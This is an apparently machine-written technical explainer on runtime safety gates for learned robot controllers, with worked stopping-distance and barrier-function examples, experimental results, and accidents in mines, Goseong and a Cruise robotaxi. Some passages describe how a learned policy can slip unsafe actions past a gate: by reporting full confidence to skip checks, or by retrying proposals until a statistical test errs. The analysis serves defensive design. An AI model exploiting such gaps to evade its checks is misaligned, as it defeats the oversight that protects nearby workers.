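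After the collision, the mine fitted such equipment to the excavator. A dozer now triggers an alert at 25 metres from the excavator's centre of rotation and stops at 20 metres. In effect, the mine added a separation distance inside the geofence. Everyone who enters the area must also carry a device that can stop all the dozers within 400 metres. According to the NSW Resources Regulator, the mine no longer needs earth banks inside the area. Doing without the banks is questionable, because the new distance depends on satellite positioning, and a bank still works when positioning fails.

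A boundary can also be set in the control system without being marked on the ground. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes a night-time collision in Western Australia between an autonomous haul truck and a water cart with a driver. The control room had directed the truck to turn at an intersection that was in its digital map but had no signs or markings on site. The truck detected the cart but was travelling at about 40 kilometres per hour and could not stop in time. The driver suffered minor injuries. The cart had a display for monitoring the truck's path, but the driver was not fully aware of where the truck was going. Signs or markings would have warned the driver even without the display.

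WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) describes a near miss in which a protected zone disappeared. After a communications trailer failed, two autonomous trucks stopped because nearby vehicles had lost contact with the network. The system kept a "safety bubble" around those vehicles, which held the trucks in place. Staff thought the trucks themselves had lost contact and began switching off the other vehicles. When they switched off the last disconnected vehicle, the bubble vanished and the trucks drove forward as two workers were about to board them. One worker got into the cab and took control, and the other moved out of the way.

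The trucks had not detected either worker. The bubble applied to the vehicles, so it gave people on foot no protection of their own. WorkSafe WA recommended that mines define the states in which people may approach a truck and make those states recognisable in the field.

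## How a gate checks a learned controller's actions

A gate passes, changes or rejects each action that the learned controller proposes before the action reaches the motors. The safety functions described so far react to what a machine is already doing. If the controller proposes a fast swing towards the walkway, a gate can slow the swing and let the arm keep working, whereas a speed monitor can only stop the arm once it is moving too fast.

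To check an action, the gate needs a model that predicts the action's effect, so it is more complicated than a monitor and harder to verify. But if the machine's safety depends on the gate alone, the manufacturer can retrain or replace the policy without making a new safety argument. This matters because developers may release new versions of a policy much faster than anyone can reassess a whole machine. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, call this property "separation" and try to state exactly when it holds.

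A gate that protects people is a safety function and needs a Performance Level like any other. A manufacturer can avoid relying on the gate for protection by keeping a conventional scanner and speed monitor that can stop the arm. The gate then only reduces how often they have to stop it, and an error in the gate does not remove the protection.

### The Simplex architecture

Wan and colleagues trace the modern gate to the Simplex architecture, which engineers proposed in the 1990s for upgrading control software while a system was running. Simplex combines a high-performance controller, a monitor, and a simpler, verified fallback controller.

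In each control cycle, the main controller proposes an action and the monitor predicts the resulting state. If the fallback controller could still bring the machine to a safe state from there, the action goes to the motors. Otherwise the fallback takes over. The monitor has to look beyond the next action because a cart half a metre from a wall may not hit it in the next tenth of a second but may already be moving too fast to stop in time.

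Suppose a learned controller drives a cart straight at a wall at v = 2 metres per second. The fallback brakes at a = 2 metres per second squared, and T = 0.1 seconds pass between the measurement and the start of braking. To stop, the cart needs

d = vT + v²/(2a) = 0.2 m + 1.0 m = 1.2 m

The gate must therefore act when the wall is 1.2 metres away. At 3 metres per second it would have to act at 2.55 metres, so the boundary depends on both distance and speed. The calculation does not use any information about the learned controller. The controller's policy affects how often the cart reaches the boundary, but the cart would stop in time even if a reckless policy reached it on every trip.

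The designer also needs a rule for handing control back. If the main controller resumed at the same boundary, the two controllers could alternate several times a second and shake the cart. Designers usually return control only when the cart is well clear of the boundary.

### Control barrier functions

Simplex leaves the proposed action unchanged until the last moment and then replaces it completely. A filter that uses a control barrier function instead changes the action gradually as the machine approaches the boundary. The designer defines a function h of the machine's state x that is positive inside the safe region and zero on its edge. The safe set is

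C = { x : h(x) ≥ 0 }

To keep the machine inside C, the filter requires

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant. This condition lets h fall, but more and more slowly as it nears zero. If the machine starts with a positive value h(0), then h stays at or above h(0)e^(−γt) and never becomes negative. The function counts as a control barrier function only if, in every state in C, the machine can carry out at least one action that meets the condition.

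Among the actions that do, the filter chooses the one closest to the policy's proposal u:

minimise ‖u′ − u‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh

If u already meets the condition, the filter passes it unchanged.

For the cart, h can be the distance that would remain to the wall after a full stop. At 2 metres per second, this is the current distance minus 1.2 metres. Let u be the acceleration, with negative values for braking. If the filter treats the distance covered during the delay as already travelled, the condition becomes

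u ≤ a(γh/v − 1)

With γ = 1 per second, a cart moving at 2 metres per second has these limits:

| Distance to the wall | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 m | 3 m | 1 m/s² |
| 3.2 m | 2 m | 0 |
| 2.2 m | 1 m | −1 m/s² |
| 1.2 m | 0 | −2 m/s² |

When the wall is 2.2 metres away and the policy outputs an acceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared, the filter makes the cart brake at 1 metre per second squared instead. If the policy outputs braking at 1.5 metres per second squared, the filter leaves that unchanged. At 1.2 metres the filter requires full braking, as Simplex does. With a larger γ, the cart can keep its speed for longer but must brake harder at the end. With γ = 2, for example, it could still hold its speed at 2.2 metres.

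Because a computer checks the condition at intervals, many filters use a discrete-time version, which requires h after the next step to be at least (1 − c) times its present value. Each step can then use up at most a fraction c of the remaining margin.

An arm has several joints, so u is a list of joint commands. The permitted combination closest to the policy's proposal may move the arm in a different direction, and a learned policy may perform poorly as a result.

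### Conditions for the promise

The promise that safety attaches to the gate depends on four conditions:

- The gate's model of the machine and its surroundings is valid.
- The fallback works from every state that the gate permits.
- The gate and the fallback act in time.
- No command can reach the motors without passing the gate.

Suppose the cart's sensor overstates the distance to the wall by 0.5 metres. When it reads 1.2 metres, the wall is only 0.7 metres away. The cart covers 0.2 metres during the delay and brakes over the remaining 0.5, so it hits the wall at

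√(2² − 2 × 2 × 0.5) ≈ 1.4 m/s

It still has half of its kinetic energy. Even with a perfect sensor, the impact speed would be the same if a wet floor halved the braking to 1 metre per second squared, or if there were an extra delay of a quarter of a second. In all three cases the gate follows its rule correctly. A better policy might avoid the situation but could not restore the guarantee. If the designer knows that the sensor error never exceeds 0.5 metres, the gate can allow for it by acting at a reading of 1.7 metres.

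In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) list other ways a model can be wrong. A depth sensor may miss a transparent obstacle, a heavy load may lengthen the stopping distance, or a person may step into the robot's path just after the check. Their gate contains no learned parts, and they limit its guarantee to hazards its model includes.

The same gate keeps the fallback available by simulating a proposed sequence of actions and checking that the robot could still brake safely at the end of the part it will execute. If no proposal passes, the robot stops. If stopping does not resolve the situation, the robot can reverse a short way to a state where some proposal had passed, request new proposals, and finally call a human operator.

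This condition is much harder to meet for a walking robot, whose fallback has to lower it safely to the ground. The gate would have to reject every step that leads to a posture from which the fallback fails, and engineers would first have to identify those postures.

On timing, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning and the computing behind it, add up the delays from sensor to actuator, including processing, waiting and network transmission. If L is the total delay and D is the time physically available, the requirement is

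Pr(L > D) < P_miss

where P_miss is the tolerable probability of being late. An average says little about this. Suppose the cart's delay is normally 0.1 seconds but reaches 0.35 seconds in one of every 10,000 cycles. At ten cycles a second, this happens about every 17 minutes, and the cart hits the wall if it happens at the boundary.

The deadline applies to the gate and the fallback, not the policy, so a slow policy need not be dangerous. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, the gate took 14 milliseconds on the robot's own computer, while the learned component that ranked the proposals typically took 590 milliseconds to make a complete decision. The gate never waits for the ranking, but it needs its own fresh measurements because the data the policy used is already old by the time the policy decides.

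A bypass that violates the last condition can be hard to spot. The computer that runs the policy may sit on the same network as the motor drives, or a maintenance mode may switch the gate off. Wan and colleagues give the example of a rule that skips the check when the policy reports high confidence. Under that rule, a policy that always reported full confidence would avoid every check. The gate can safely use information from the policy if that information can only narrow the range of permitted actions.

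### Repeated proposals

Some gates test each proposed action statistically, for example with a learned model that estimates its risk or a batch of simulated outcomes. Wan and colleagues argue that this common design breaks the safety guarantee. Their paper is a preprint, marked draft version 0.5, so its proofs may still change.

Suppose the test wrongly admits 5% of unsafe actions. For a single unsafe proposal, the risk is 5%. But many learned controllers generate several candidates, or try again after a rejection. If all the candidates are unsafe and the test's errors are independent, the probability that the gate admits at least one of k candidates is

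1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

This gives 0.40 after 10 tries and 0.92 after 50. It can happen whenever the controller keeps proposing different actions until one passes, even if the controller is not working against the gate.

The figures depend on both assumptions. If most candidates are safe, a safe one will often pass first. If one error affects every candidate in the same way, as when a camera misplaces the wall, the probability stays at 5% however many candidates there are. If the errors never coincide, the probability rises faster, to 50% after 10 tries and 100% after 20. A designer seldom knows which case applies, and so can infer little about the risk per decision from a 5% error rate per action.

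The draft's remedy is to certify all the permitted actions together. Before checking any proposal, the gate works out a set of actions that it can show to be safe, and it then passes only proposals in that set. The designer has to limit the probability that the set contains any unsafe action. If this probability is 5%, the risk of passing an unsafe action in that decision is at most 5%, whether the controller makes one proposal or fifty.

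The draft's separation theorem covers a single decision and every controller that could sit behind the gate, including those that know the machine's true state and look for the gate's mistakes. The highest probability that any of them gets an unsafe action executed equals the probability that the set of actions the gate allows contains an unsafe one. This worst-case risk cannot be higher, because an unsafe action can pass only if it is in the set, and it cannot be lower, because some controller would choose an unsafe action whenever the set contains one.

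Here, an action is "unsafe" if nobody can show that the machine stays within its limits and the fallback remains available. Such an action may turn out to be harmless. The theorem therefore shows that a reliable gate requires certifying the whole set, but a machine can also avoid accidents for reasons the gate does not capture.

Over a whole run, the draft bounds the probability of a violation by

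Γ + Σε_t + η

Γ is the probability that the true state ever falls outside the gate's computed range of possible states. ε_t is the probability that the calculation at step t admits an action it should have excluded. η is the risk that remains in the design-time verification, including verification of the fallback.

The sum over all steps can become large. At ten checks a second, or 36,000 an hour, an error probability of one in a million per check adds up to 3.6% an hour. To keep the sum below 10⁻⁶ per hour, the upper limit for PL d, the probability per check would have to be below about 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹, which would be hard to demonstrate by testing. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend a deterministic calculation, which makes every ε_t zero and leaves statistical uncertainty only in the state estimate.

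For the cart with the inaccurate sensor, the gate permits only accelerations that are safe at every distance consistent with the reading. If the sensor reads 2.2 metres and may be wrong by up to 0.5 metres, the gate assumes 1.7 metres. Then h is 0.5 metres and the cart must brake at 1.5 metres per second squared or harder. A more accurate sensor would permit gentler braking at the same level of safety.

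The estimated ranges have to contain the true values of all quantities at once. If a robot's state consists of 13 independent values, each with its own 95% range, all 13 true values lie within their ranges only 51% of the time.

Simplex and control barrier functions both fit this scheme. A barrier filter checks each proposed action against a set of permitted actions, so repeated proposals do not weaken it as long as its model and state measurement are correct. Classical Simplex checks one proposed action per cycle using a fixed rule.

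The draft contains no experiments and covers only one gate on one route to the actuators. It does not explain how to calculate the safe actions for a real robot, which is usually the hardest part. It does derive a limit on any gate whose sensors cannot distinguish two situations that call for different actions. Its claim that the policy affects only performance needs care in practice, because a poor policy triggers the fallback more often, and each activation may wear a contactor or risk dropping a load. Engineers would have to calculate η for a policy that triggers the fallback as often as possible. Otherwise, retraining the policy could make that value invalid.

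### Tests on a real arm

In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025), Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues tested a gate on a real robot arm that worked close to people. Most of the tests used a diffusion policy, a neural network that learns from human demonstrations and turns random noise into a short sequence of actions.

Their gate keeps the arm on the path the policy has planned and changes only its speed. It calculates all the positions the arm and the person could reach in the next moments, assuming limits on the person's speed and on measurement errors. Before each step, the gate checks that the arm could take it and then stop along the same path without breaking the safety rule. If the check fails, the arm carries out the most recent stopping plan that passed. One check took about 0.2 milliseconds.

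The safety rules follow ISO/TS 15066. In the sorting task, the arm had to be stationary whenever contact was possible. In the other two tasks, contact was acceptable below an energy limit. The limit was 0.265 joules for a hand that can move away, 0.014 joules for a trapped hand and 0.001 joules for a fork near the face. An arm with a moving mass of 5 kg would have to slow to 2 centimetres per second to meet the fork limit.

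| Task | Policy | Unsafe time without the gate | Success without the gate | Success with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks beside a person | Diffusion | 67% | 77% | 80% |
| Taking a block from a hand | Diffusion | 32% | 100% | 97% |
| Taking a block from a hand | SmolVLA | 41% | 77% | 80% |
| Feeding | Diffusion | 85% | 63% | 63% |

SmolVLA is a small vision-language-action model, which turns images and a written instruction into robot actions. Adding the gate reduced the average share of time the arm spent in an unsafe state from 56% to zero, while the success rate barely changed, from 79% to 80%. Each figure comes from 30 runs.

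The 56% means that the arm was moving too fast for a contact that the calculation could not rule out, not that it kept hitting people. The score applies the same rule as the gate, so it would not reveal a mistake in the rule. For feeding, the measured runs used a printed face with a hole for the mouth, and a person took part only in a separate demonstration. Zero violations in 120 runs is also compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 2.5% of runs, at 95% confidence. The case for safety therefore rests mainly on the proof, which assumes that the limits on human speed and sensor error are correct.

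On the sorting task, Römer and colleagues also compared their gate with a control barrier function. The success rate was 43% with the barrier function and 80% with the gate's path-consistent braking. The barrier function pushed the arm away from the person and off its planned path, often into positions that did not appear in the demonstrations, and the policy could not recover. In a simulation of three tasks with a moving ball as the obstacle, the average success rate was 4% with the barrier function and about 70% with path-consistent braking.

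The simulation also showed a drop in success that the tests on the real arm did not. With its usual controller and no gate, the policy succeeded in 91% of runs. To use the gate, the team had to convert the policy's commands into joint movements, and this alone lowered success to 70%, probably because of small errors in the conversion. Switching the gate on then made almost no difference. The team had also left speed out of the policy's inputs so that a slowed arm would not look unfamiliar to it. The safety argument may hold for any policy, but the team had to adapt this one somewhat to the gate for it to perform well.

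### What to do after a rejection

Braking worked well because a person who blocks the arm's path will usually move away, and the policy can then continue. Römer and colleagues leave stationary obstacles to future work, and an experiment on battery recycling suggests why such obstacles are harder to handle.

In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) used only simulation. A robot carried objects, all assumed to be electrically conductive, past a charged battery module. An object that bridges both terminals can cause a short circuit, so the team counted a run as hazardous if the object came within 20 millimetres of both terminals at once. OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model with seven billion parameters, controlled the robot, and the team did not retrain it for the gate.

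The team compared four responses to a rejected action. The arm could hold its position, retreat from the terminals, make the smallest change that met a barrier condition, or take the first acceptable action from a list that began with those closest to the proposal. For a gate that rejected actions leading close to both terminals, the results were:

| Response | Hazardous runs | Task success | Actions rejected |
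|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 26.9% | 44.8% | – |
| Hold | 3.6% | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| Retreat | 1.6% | 42.7% | 2.0% |
| Smallest change | 14.1% | 46.9% | 1.7% |
| First acceptable action | 21.9% | 50.0% | 3.5% |

Holding cut the success rate by two thirds, probably because the terminals do not move, so the policy receives the same input and repeats the action the gate just rejected. The high share of rejected actions fits this explanation. Retreating gave the policy a new starting point and was also the safest response.

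The two responses that stayed close to the policy's proposal left many more hazards. Cao and colleagues explain that a small correction keeps the object near the boundary, where it can repeatedly come too close. This is a weakness of changing the action as little as possible, but the experiment is not a fair test of barrier functions in general. The filter solved the barrier condition only approximately and had no formal guarantee. All the responses also used a 20-millimetre margin, the same distance that counted as a hazard, so any overshoot made a run hazardous. A wider margin might have helped the barrier filter more than the others.

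The team then gave wrong measurements to a gate whose rule kept the object 10 millimetres from each terminal and made the arm retreat. With exact measurements, 1.6% of runs were hazardous. Errors in the terminals' positions with a standard deviation of 20 millimetres raised this to 9.4%. Errors of only 10 millimetres in the object's size raised it to 12%, because a gate that underestimates the object's size overestimates its distance from both terminals. A workspace limit has the same problem if an integrator enters too short a gripper length.

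When the team switched to a second policy, which carried a bowl, but kept the old margins, the same rule reduced hazardous runs only from 9.4% to 6.2%. Cao and colleagues conclude that engineers should reset the margins when the shape of the load changes. A manufacturer can therefore replace the policy behind a valid gate, but may need new calculations for a new gripper or a different casting.

### Hazards outside the gate's model

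The gate that Zhong and colleagues built covers more hazards, including collisions, joint and speed limits, loss of balance and forbidden areas. The team works for a Chinese robotics company and tested the gate only in simulation, with 600 runs per configuration. Without a gate, 18% of runs included a collision and 54% succeeded. Checking for collisions one step ahead reduced the collision rate to 11%. The full gate, which also checks that the robot can still stop, reduced it to 4%, and 55% of runs succeeded. Some of this further reduction in collisions may come from the full gate's other checks.

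The robot got stuck in 17% of runs, up from 12%. Some collisions still occurred because the guarantee covers only what the gate's model contains. When the team added a learned model that ranked the proposals by expected risk and progress, success rose to 62% and the robot got stuck in only 9% of runs. The safety argument did not depend on the ranking, which could not admit an action that the gate rejected.

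A simulation of road vehicles shows more clearly what happens when a rule is missing. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) inserted faulty commands that made a car skip a checkpoint, enter a restricted area or exceed its fuel budget. A Simplex gate that checked for collisions and road edges detected none of these faults. With or without this gate, the car completed its mission in 44% of runs, and its rate of entering restricted areas was 31%. A gate that also predicted whether the car could still complete its mission raised the completion rate to 73% and lowered the rate of entering restricted areas to 15%.

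This is expected because the Simplex gate had no rules about checkpoints or restricted areas. A gate that checks only speed and clearance would likewise allow a factory truck to enter a forbidden aisle at a safe speed.

### When the gate is learned

Engineers wrote the rules for all the gates described so far. It is hard to write such rules when a robot senses its surroundings only through a camera, because there may be no simple formula that links an image to a stopping distance. One alternative is to train the gate as well as the controller.

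Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, trained a neural network to estimate from images how safe a vehicle would remain if it took the proposed action and then switched to a learned fallback. The fallback takes over when the estimate falls below a threshold. At each step, the method compares its previous estimate with what it observes next and becomes more cautious after errors.

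The method guarantees that, over a long run, the share of steps with an overoptimistic estimate settles at or below a level the user chooses. The paper calls this a soft guarantee, as opposed to a hard one. The first experiment used a level of 20%, which allows about 120 such errors in 600 steps and does not rule out an error at any particular step. The paper also claims only that the fallback is the safest policy available, not that it is safe.

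The method was tested only in simulation. In a simple steering task of about 600 steps, a car without a gate spent 15 steps in states counted as unsafe. A learned gate with a fixed threshold reduced this to 1.2 steps on average, and the adaptive gate reduced it to zero. With random disturbances to speed and steering, the figures were 17.8, 3.4 and 2.4. In a harder task of 1,000 steps, the car spent 287 steps in unsafe states without a gate, 140 with the fixed threshold, and between 20 and 54 with the adaptive gate, depending on the chosen level. However, the car reached far fewer goals with either gate, only about one per run compared with 5.9 without a gate.

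A step counted as unsafe when the network's own estimate was too low, so these counts do not show how often the car hit something.

A learned gate is also less independent of the controller it checks. In the harder task, the network learned from data produced by one policy, and Huriot and colleagues observed errors when the gate led the car into states unlike those in the data. A new policy would also lead the car into different states, so a manufacturer would have to retest the gate with every new policy. The adaptive threshold relaxes again after a series of accurate estimates, so in Europe the manufacturer would also have to reconcile it with the Machinery Regulation's restriction on machines that change their own safety settings.

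## Ambiguous inputs and the wrong safe response

A gate can act only on the data it receives, whether engineers wrote its rules or trained them. An input is ambiguous when it fits two situations that call for different safe responses. Suppose the camera above the bin-picking arm shows a work glove on the rim of the bin. The arm can push the glove aside if it is empty, but must stay away if a worker crouching behind the bin has a hand in the glove.

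Ambiguity can occur without a fault or an attacker. The camera may work perfectly and show the glove accurately, but the picture would look the same with a hand inside. Noise, by contrast, scatters readings around the true value, so averaging several measurements or adding a margin usually deals with it. A broken sensor gives readings that no longer follow the real situation, which a self-test or a comparison between two channels can often detect. A spoofed input is a signal that someone has made to deceive the machine.

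### Perception, commands and authority

The glove is an example of ambiguous perception, in which the machine cannot identify what is in front of it. Simple sensors have the same problem. For example, a laser scanner at ankle height gives much the same reading for a person's legs as for two posts of the same width.

Commands can be ambiguous even when the machine recognises every word. A worker who tells a robot arm to "put it down" may want it to lower a casting right away because the grip is slipping, or to return it to the bin because a colleague is reaching underneath. Lowering the casting in the second case could crush the colleague's hand. Someone whose sleeve is caught in the gripper may shout "stop" and mean "let go". A raised palm may be a stop signal or a greeting to somebody across the hall.

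Authority is ambiguous when it is unclear who controls the machine or which mode it is in. Suppose the arm receives an order to swing to the conveyor at full speed. It should carry out the order in automatic mode with the guards closed, but reject it if a technician is inside the cell and has selected set-up mode. Because the order is the same in both cases, a safe response depends on the control system having the right mode. A technician who mistakenly believes they have selected local control is in danger even if every component works. Stop commands largely avoid this problem because they work from every control station.

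### Stopping when in doubt

The usual response to an ambiguous input is to treat it as dangerous and stop the machine. This works well for the glove, because stopping prevents an injury if there is a hand in it and the factory loses a few seconds if it is empty.

The principle fails when stopping is unsafe in either situation. Suppose a sensor in the gripper registers a sudden change in force. If the casting is slipping, the gripper should tighten, but if the gripper has caught a finger, it should loosen. Stopping the arm leaves the grip as it was, so a slipping casting may still fall and a trapped finger stays trapped. A legged robot may fall if it stops abruptly. If a car brakes suddenly, the driver behind may not be able to stop in time. In August 2024 the robotaxi company Cruise recalled 1,194 driving systems that might brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind.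 The recall record, *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024), notes that such braking can increase the risk of a crash.

Stopping also fails as a policy when it happens too often. Suppose a camera system checks for people before each of the arm's 600 picks an hour. A person is within reach at one pick in 10,000, and the system wrongly stops the arm at 1% of the others. The arm then makes six needless stops an hour and one justified stop about every 17 hours, so about 99% of the stops are needless. If each takes a minute to clear, the factory loses a tenth of its production.

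People who have to meet a production target will look for a way around such a system. They may tape over a sensor, put a spare key in the switch on a guard door, or leave the arm in a maintenance mode that disables the check. If they do this during one shift in twenty, the protection is missing 5% of the time. A function with the highest dangerous failure rate that PL d allows, and a self-test that finds failures within a day, is missing on average about 0.0012% of the time. The workaround thus removes the protection for about 4,000 times as long as the hardware failures that the PL limits, and the PL calculation does not include it.

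Needless stops can also bring people closer to the machine, since somebody usually has to walk up to it and fix the cause. eLCOSH's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018) describes a water-bottling plant where plastic strips torn from pallet wrapping often obstructed the sensors of driverless forklifts. In December 2015, the raised forks of one of these vehicles came down on a worker and killed him. Better wrapping would have removed a reason to approach the vehicles without making their sensors less sensitive.

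The EU Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse in the risk assessment, so they cannot simply blame a worker who disables a safeguard. Such misuse is easy to foresee when the safeguard stops the machine needlessly six times an hour. Under ISO 14119, the standard for interlocks on guards, designers should also consider what would motivate people to defeat the interlocks. A switch that is harder to bypass helps, but removing the needless stops also removes the motive to bypass it.

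### A limit on every gate

Designers want a gate that almost never permits a dangerous action and rarely blocks a harmless one. Wan and colleagues prove a limit on how well any gate can do both. The limit depends on how well the gate's data distinguish dangerous situations from harmless ones.

Consider an action that is safe in situation x and unsafe in situation x′, such as reaching across the rim when the glove is empty and when it contains a hand. Three quantities matter:

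- α is the probability that the gate permits an unsafe action in x′, with the hand there.
- β is the probability that it blocks the reach in x, with the glove empty. The gate's usefulness is 1 − β.
- δ is the total-variation distance between the data in the two situations, which measures how distinguishable they are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities of any event in the data, so it is 0 if the data look exactly alike and 1 if they never overlap.

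The theorem states that

α + β + δ ≥ 1

The gate's output depends only on its data, so its probability of permitting the reach can differ between the two situations by at most δ. If it permits the reach with probability at most α when a hand is there, it permits the reach with probability at most α + δ when the glove is empty. Its usefulness therefore cannot exceed α + δ.

With a risk of α = 0.01 and a distinguishability of δ = 0.1,

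1 − β ≤ 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.11

The gate can permit at most 11% of the harmless reaches. To see why, suppose one empty glove in ten lies so flat that it cannot contain a hand, and the rest look exactly like gloves with hands in them. The gate can permit every reach for a flat glove. It can permit at most one in a hundred of the other reaches, because it would permit the same share if the gloves had hands in them, so its usefulness is at most 10.9%.

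A real gate may do much worse than the limit. Suppose an image-recognition program scores each picture, and the scores for empty and occupied gloves form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. With the same δ of 0.1, the best possible gate with a 1% risk permits only about 2% of the harmless reaches.

The risk α applies only when the dangerous situation is present. If one glove in 1,000 contains a hand, an α of 0.01 means one dangerous permission per 100,000 gloves. That low rate might lead a designer to accept an α of 0.2, which raises the limit on usefulness to 30%, but a worker whose hand is in the glove would then face a one-in-five chance that the gate lets the arm reach across. The estimate of one in 1,000 may also be wrong for a different shift or factory.

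Better computation, such as a larger neural network, can bring a poor gate closer to the limit, but it cannot raise δ because it still works from the same data. A new kind of measurement can raise δ, and therefore the limit. If a thermal camera increased δ to 0.95, the gate could be useful up to 96% of the time at the same 1% risk.

More measurements of the same kind help only if each adds information. In the bell-curve example, 100 independent pictures would raise the best possible usefulness from 2% to about 57%. But 100 pictures of the same glove from the same position are hardly independent, because a hand hidden in one is hidden in all of them. Moving the camera would help more. Stored data also help distinguish the two situations, for example if the system recorded a worker walking behind the bin a minute ago and nobody coming out.

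A machine can also operate safely without resolving the ambiguity, and Wan and colleagues describe three ways to do so. The designer can prevent the dangerous situation, for example with a screen that keeps hands off the rim. The gate can restrict the machine to actions that are safe in both situations, such as taking castings from the far side of the bin. If no such action exists, the gate can hand control to the fallback controller. The theorem allows all three, but the fallback must itself be safe in both situations.

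### The box in the worker's hands

On the evening of 7 November 2023, an industrial robot killed a man at a vegetable-packing plant in Goseong, South Korea. He worked for a robot company and was checking the robot's sensor, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident*. The robot lifted boxes of bell peppers onto pallets. Early coverage, including The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023), reported that the robot had apparently failed to distinguish the man from a box.

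An unnamed police official soon rejected this explanation. *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*, an Associated Press report by Kim Tong-hyung, quotes the official as saying that this was clearly not a case of a robot confusing a human with a box. The robot's sensors were designed to identify boxes. Security video showed the man moving near the robot with a box in his hands, which had probably triggered it. The robot's arms then grabbed him and pressed him against a conveyor belt.

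If the official was right, the sensor correctly detected a box, and the robot followed its ordinary rule of picking up a box when it detected one. The signal was ambiguous because it fitted both a box waiting on the conveyor and a box in somebody's hands. A more accurate box detector would have given the same signal.

The safe response was to stand still while the man was within reach. This would have been safe in both situations, since a box on the conveyor can be handled later. To override the box sensor, the robot needed some other way to detect people, such as a scanner or a switch on a guard door. Kim's report does not mention whether the plant had such safeguards or which mode the robot was in.

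This account rests on preliminary police statements. The police thought human error was more likely than a problem with the machine, but were still checking for defects. Both may have contributed, because a better-designed safeguard could have made a technician's mistake harmless. Ambiguous inputs are also likely during inspections, because a box that someone holds up to test a sensor gives the same signal as a box for packing. In March 2023, a robot at a car-parts factory in Gunsan had seriously injured another worker who was examining it.

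The accident did not involve a learned controller. In CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023), Kang Jin-gi, head of investigations at the local police station, described the robot as a machine that simply picks up boxes and puts them on pallets. A learned controller using the same box sensor would have had the same problem.

### The collision that Cruise's software misread

An accident five weeks earlier involved far more sophisticated sensors. On 2 October 2023 a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in the next lane. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled over, dragging her underneath. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the crash from the investigation reports that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent.

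| Time from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 s | She enters the taxi's lane, about 6.6 metres ahead |
| 0 s | The taxi hits her at about 30 km/h, and its software classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 1.78 s | The taxi comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over |
| 3.8 s | A front wheel spins because her body is resisting the movement |
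| 5.8 s | The wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, which slows the taxi |
| 8.8 s | The taxi stops for good, having dragged her about 6 metres |

Immediately before the impact, the taxi's lidar sensors, which measure distance with lasers, had only her raised leg in view. According to Exponent, quoted in The Autopian, the collision detection system therefore placed her at the side of the taxi instead of in front of it. Cruise explains in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that the response to a collision depended on characteristics such as the location of the impact and its apparent severity. In many cases the taxi would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was. The software classified this collision as a side impact and directed the taxi to pull over.

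The taxi also failed to identify that it was already in the lane next to the kerb, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. Koopman reports that a mapping error contributed to the decision to move.

The safe response was to stay put, and Cruise states that its updated software would have done so. The lidar data alone may have made a side impact hard to distinguish from a person under the front of the car. But the taxi had also started tracking the pedestrian 38 seconds before the impact, its camera had captured the Nissan hitting her, and a wide-angle camera showed her feet and lower legs until the final stop. In the theorem's terms, δ was probably small for the data that determined the classification but much larger for everything the taxi had recorded. Better software could therefore have helped here, whereas no analysis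 of the box signal in Goseong would have revealed the man.

Exponent's findings are somewhat more favourable to the taxi. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Exponent determined the taxi had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan. Exponent also found no hardware or software failure. Koopman's timeline, however, shows that the taxi lost track of the pedestrian two seconds before the impact and recognised her only intermittently after that. The two accounts are compatible, because a system can lose track of a pedestrian at the critical moment while every component works as designed.

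A car that stays put after every collision can block traffic or an ambulance, and another vehicle may run into it. San Francisco had already criticised Cruise for taxis that stopped in the street. Pulling over brings the car to what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman notes that this term means only a stable, stopped state and does not guarantee the lowest risk.

Koopman recommends that after a collision the taxi stay still briefly while a remote assistant looks at the camera images. In a minor side collision, this would cause only a brief obstruction. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the taxi was already moving. Had it waited, the benefit would have depended on how they interpreted the images. One of them saw the pedestrian on the bonnet and heard the bumps, yet Cruise first graded the accident as minor because the remote assistance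 team had described it that way. Waiting is therefore safer if the car stays still until it receives clear confirmation that nobody is underneath, even if staff are unsure or do not respond.

The wheel-slip check may have prevented worse injuries, because without it the taxi might have continued for up to 30 metres. The check only had to detect that the wheels were not moving the taxi as expected, and did not have to identify what was underneath. However, it acted late and slowed the taxi gradually, so the dragging continued for another three seconds.

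Road testing would probably not have revealed the fault in time. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. According to the Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California utilities regulator, the collision caused the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise vehicle in just over five million miles.

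### Commands with one meaning

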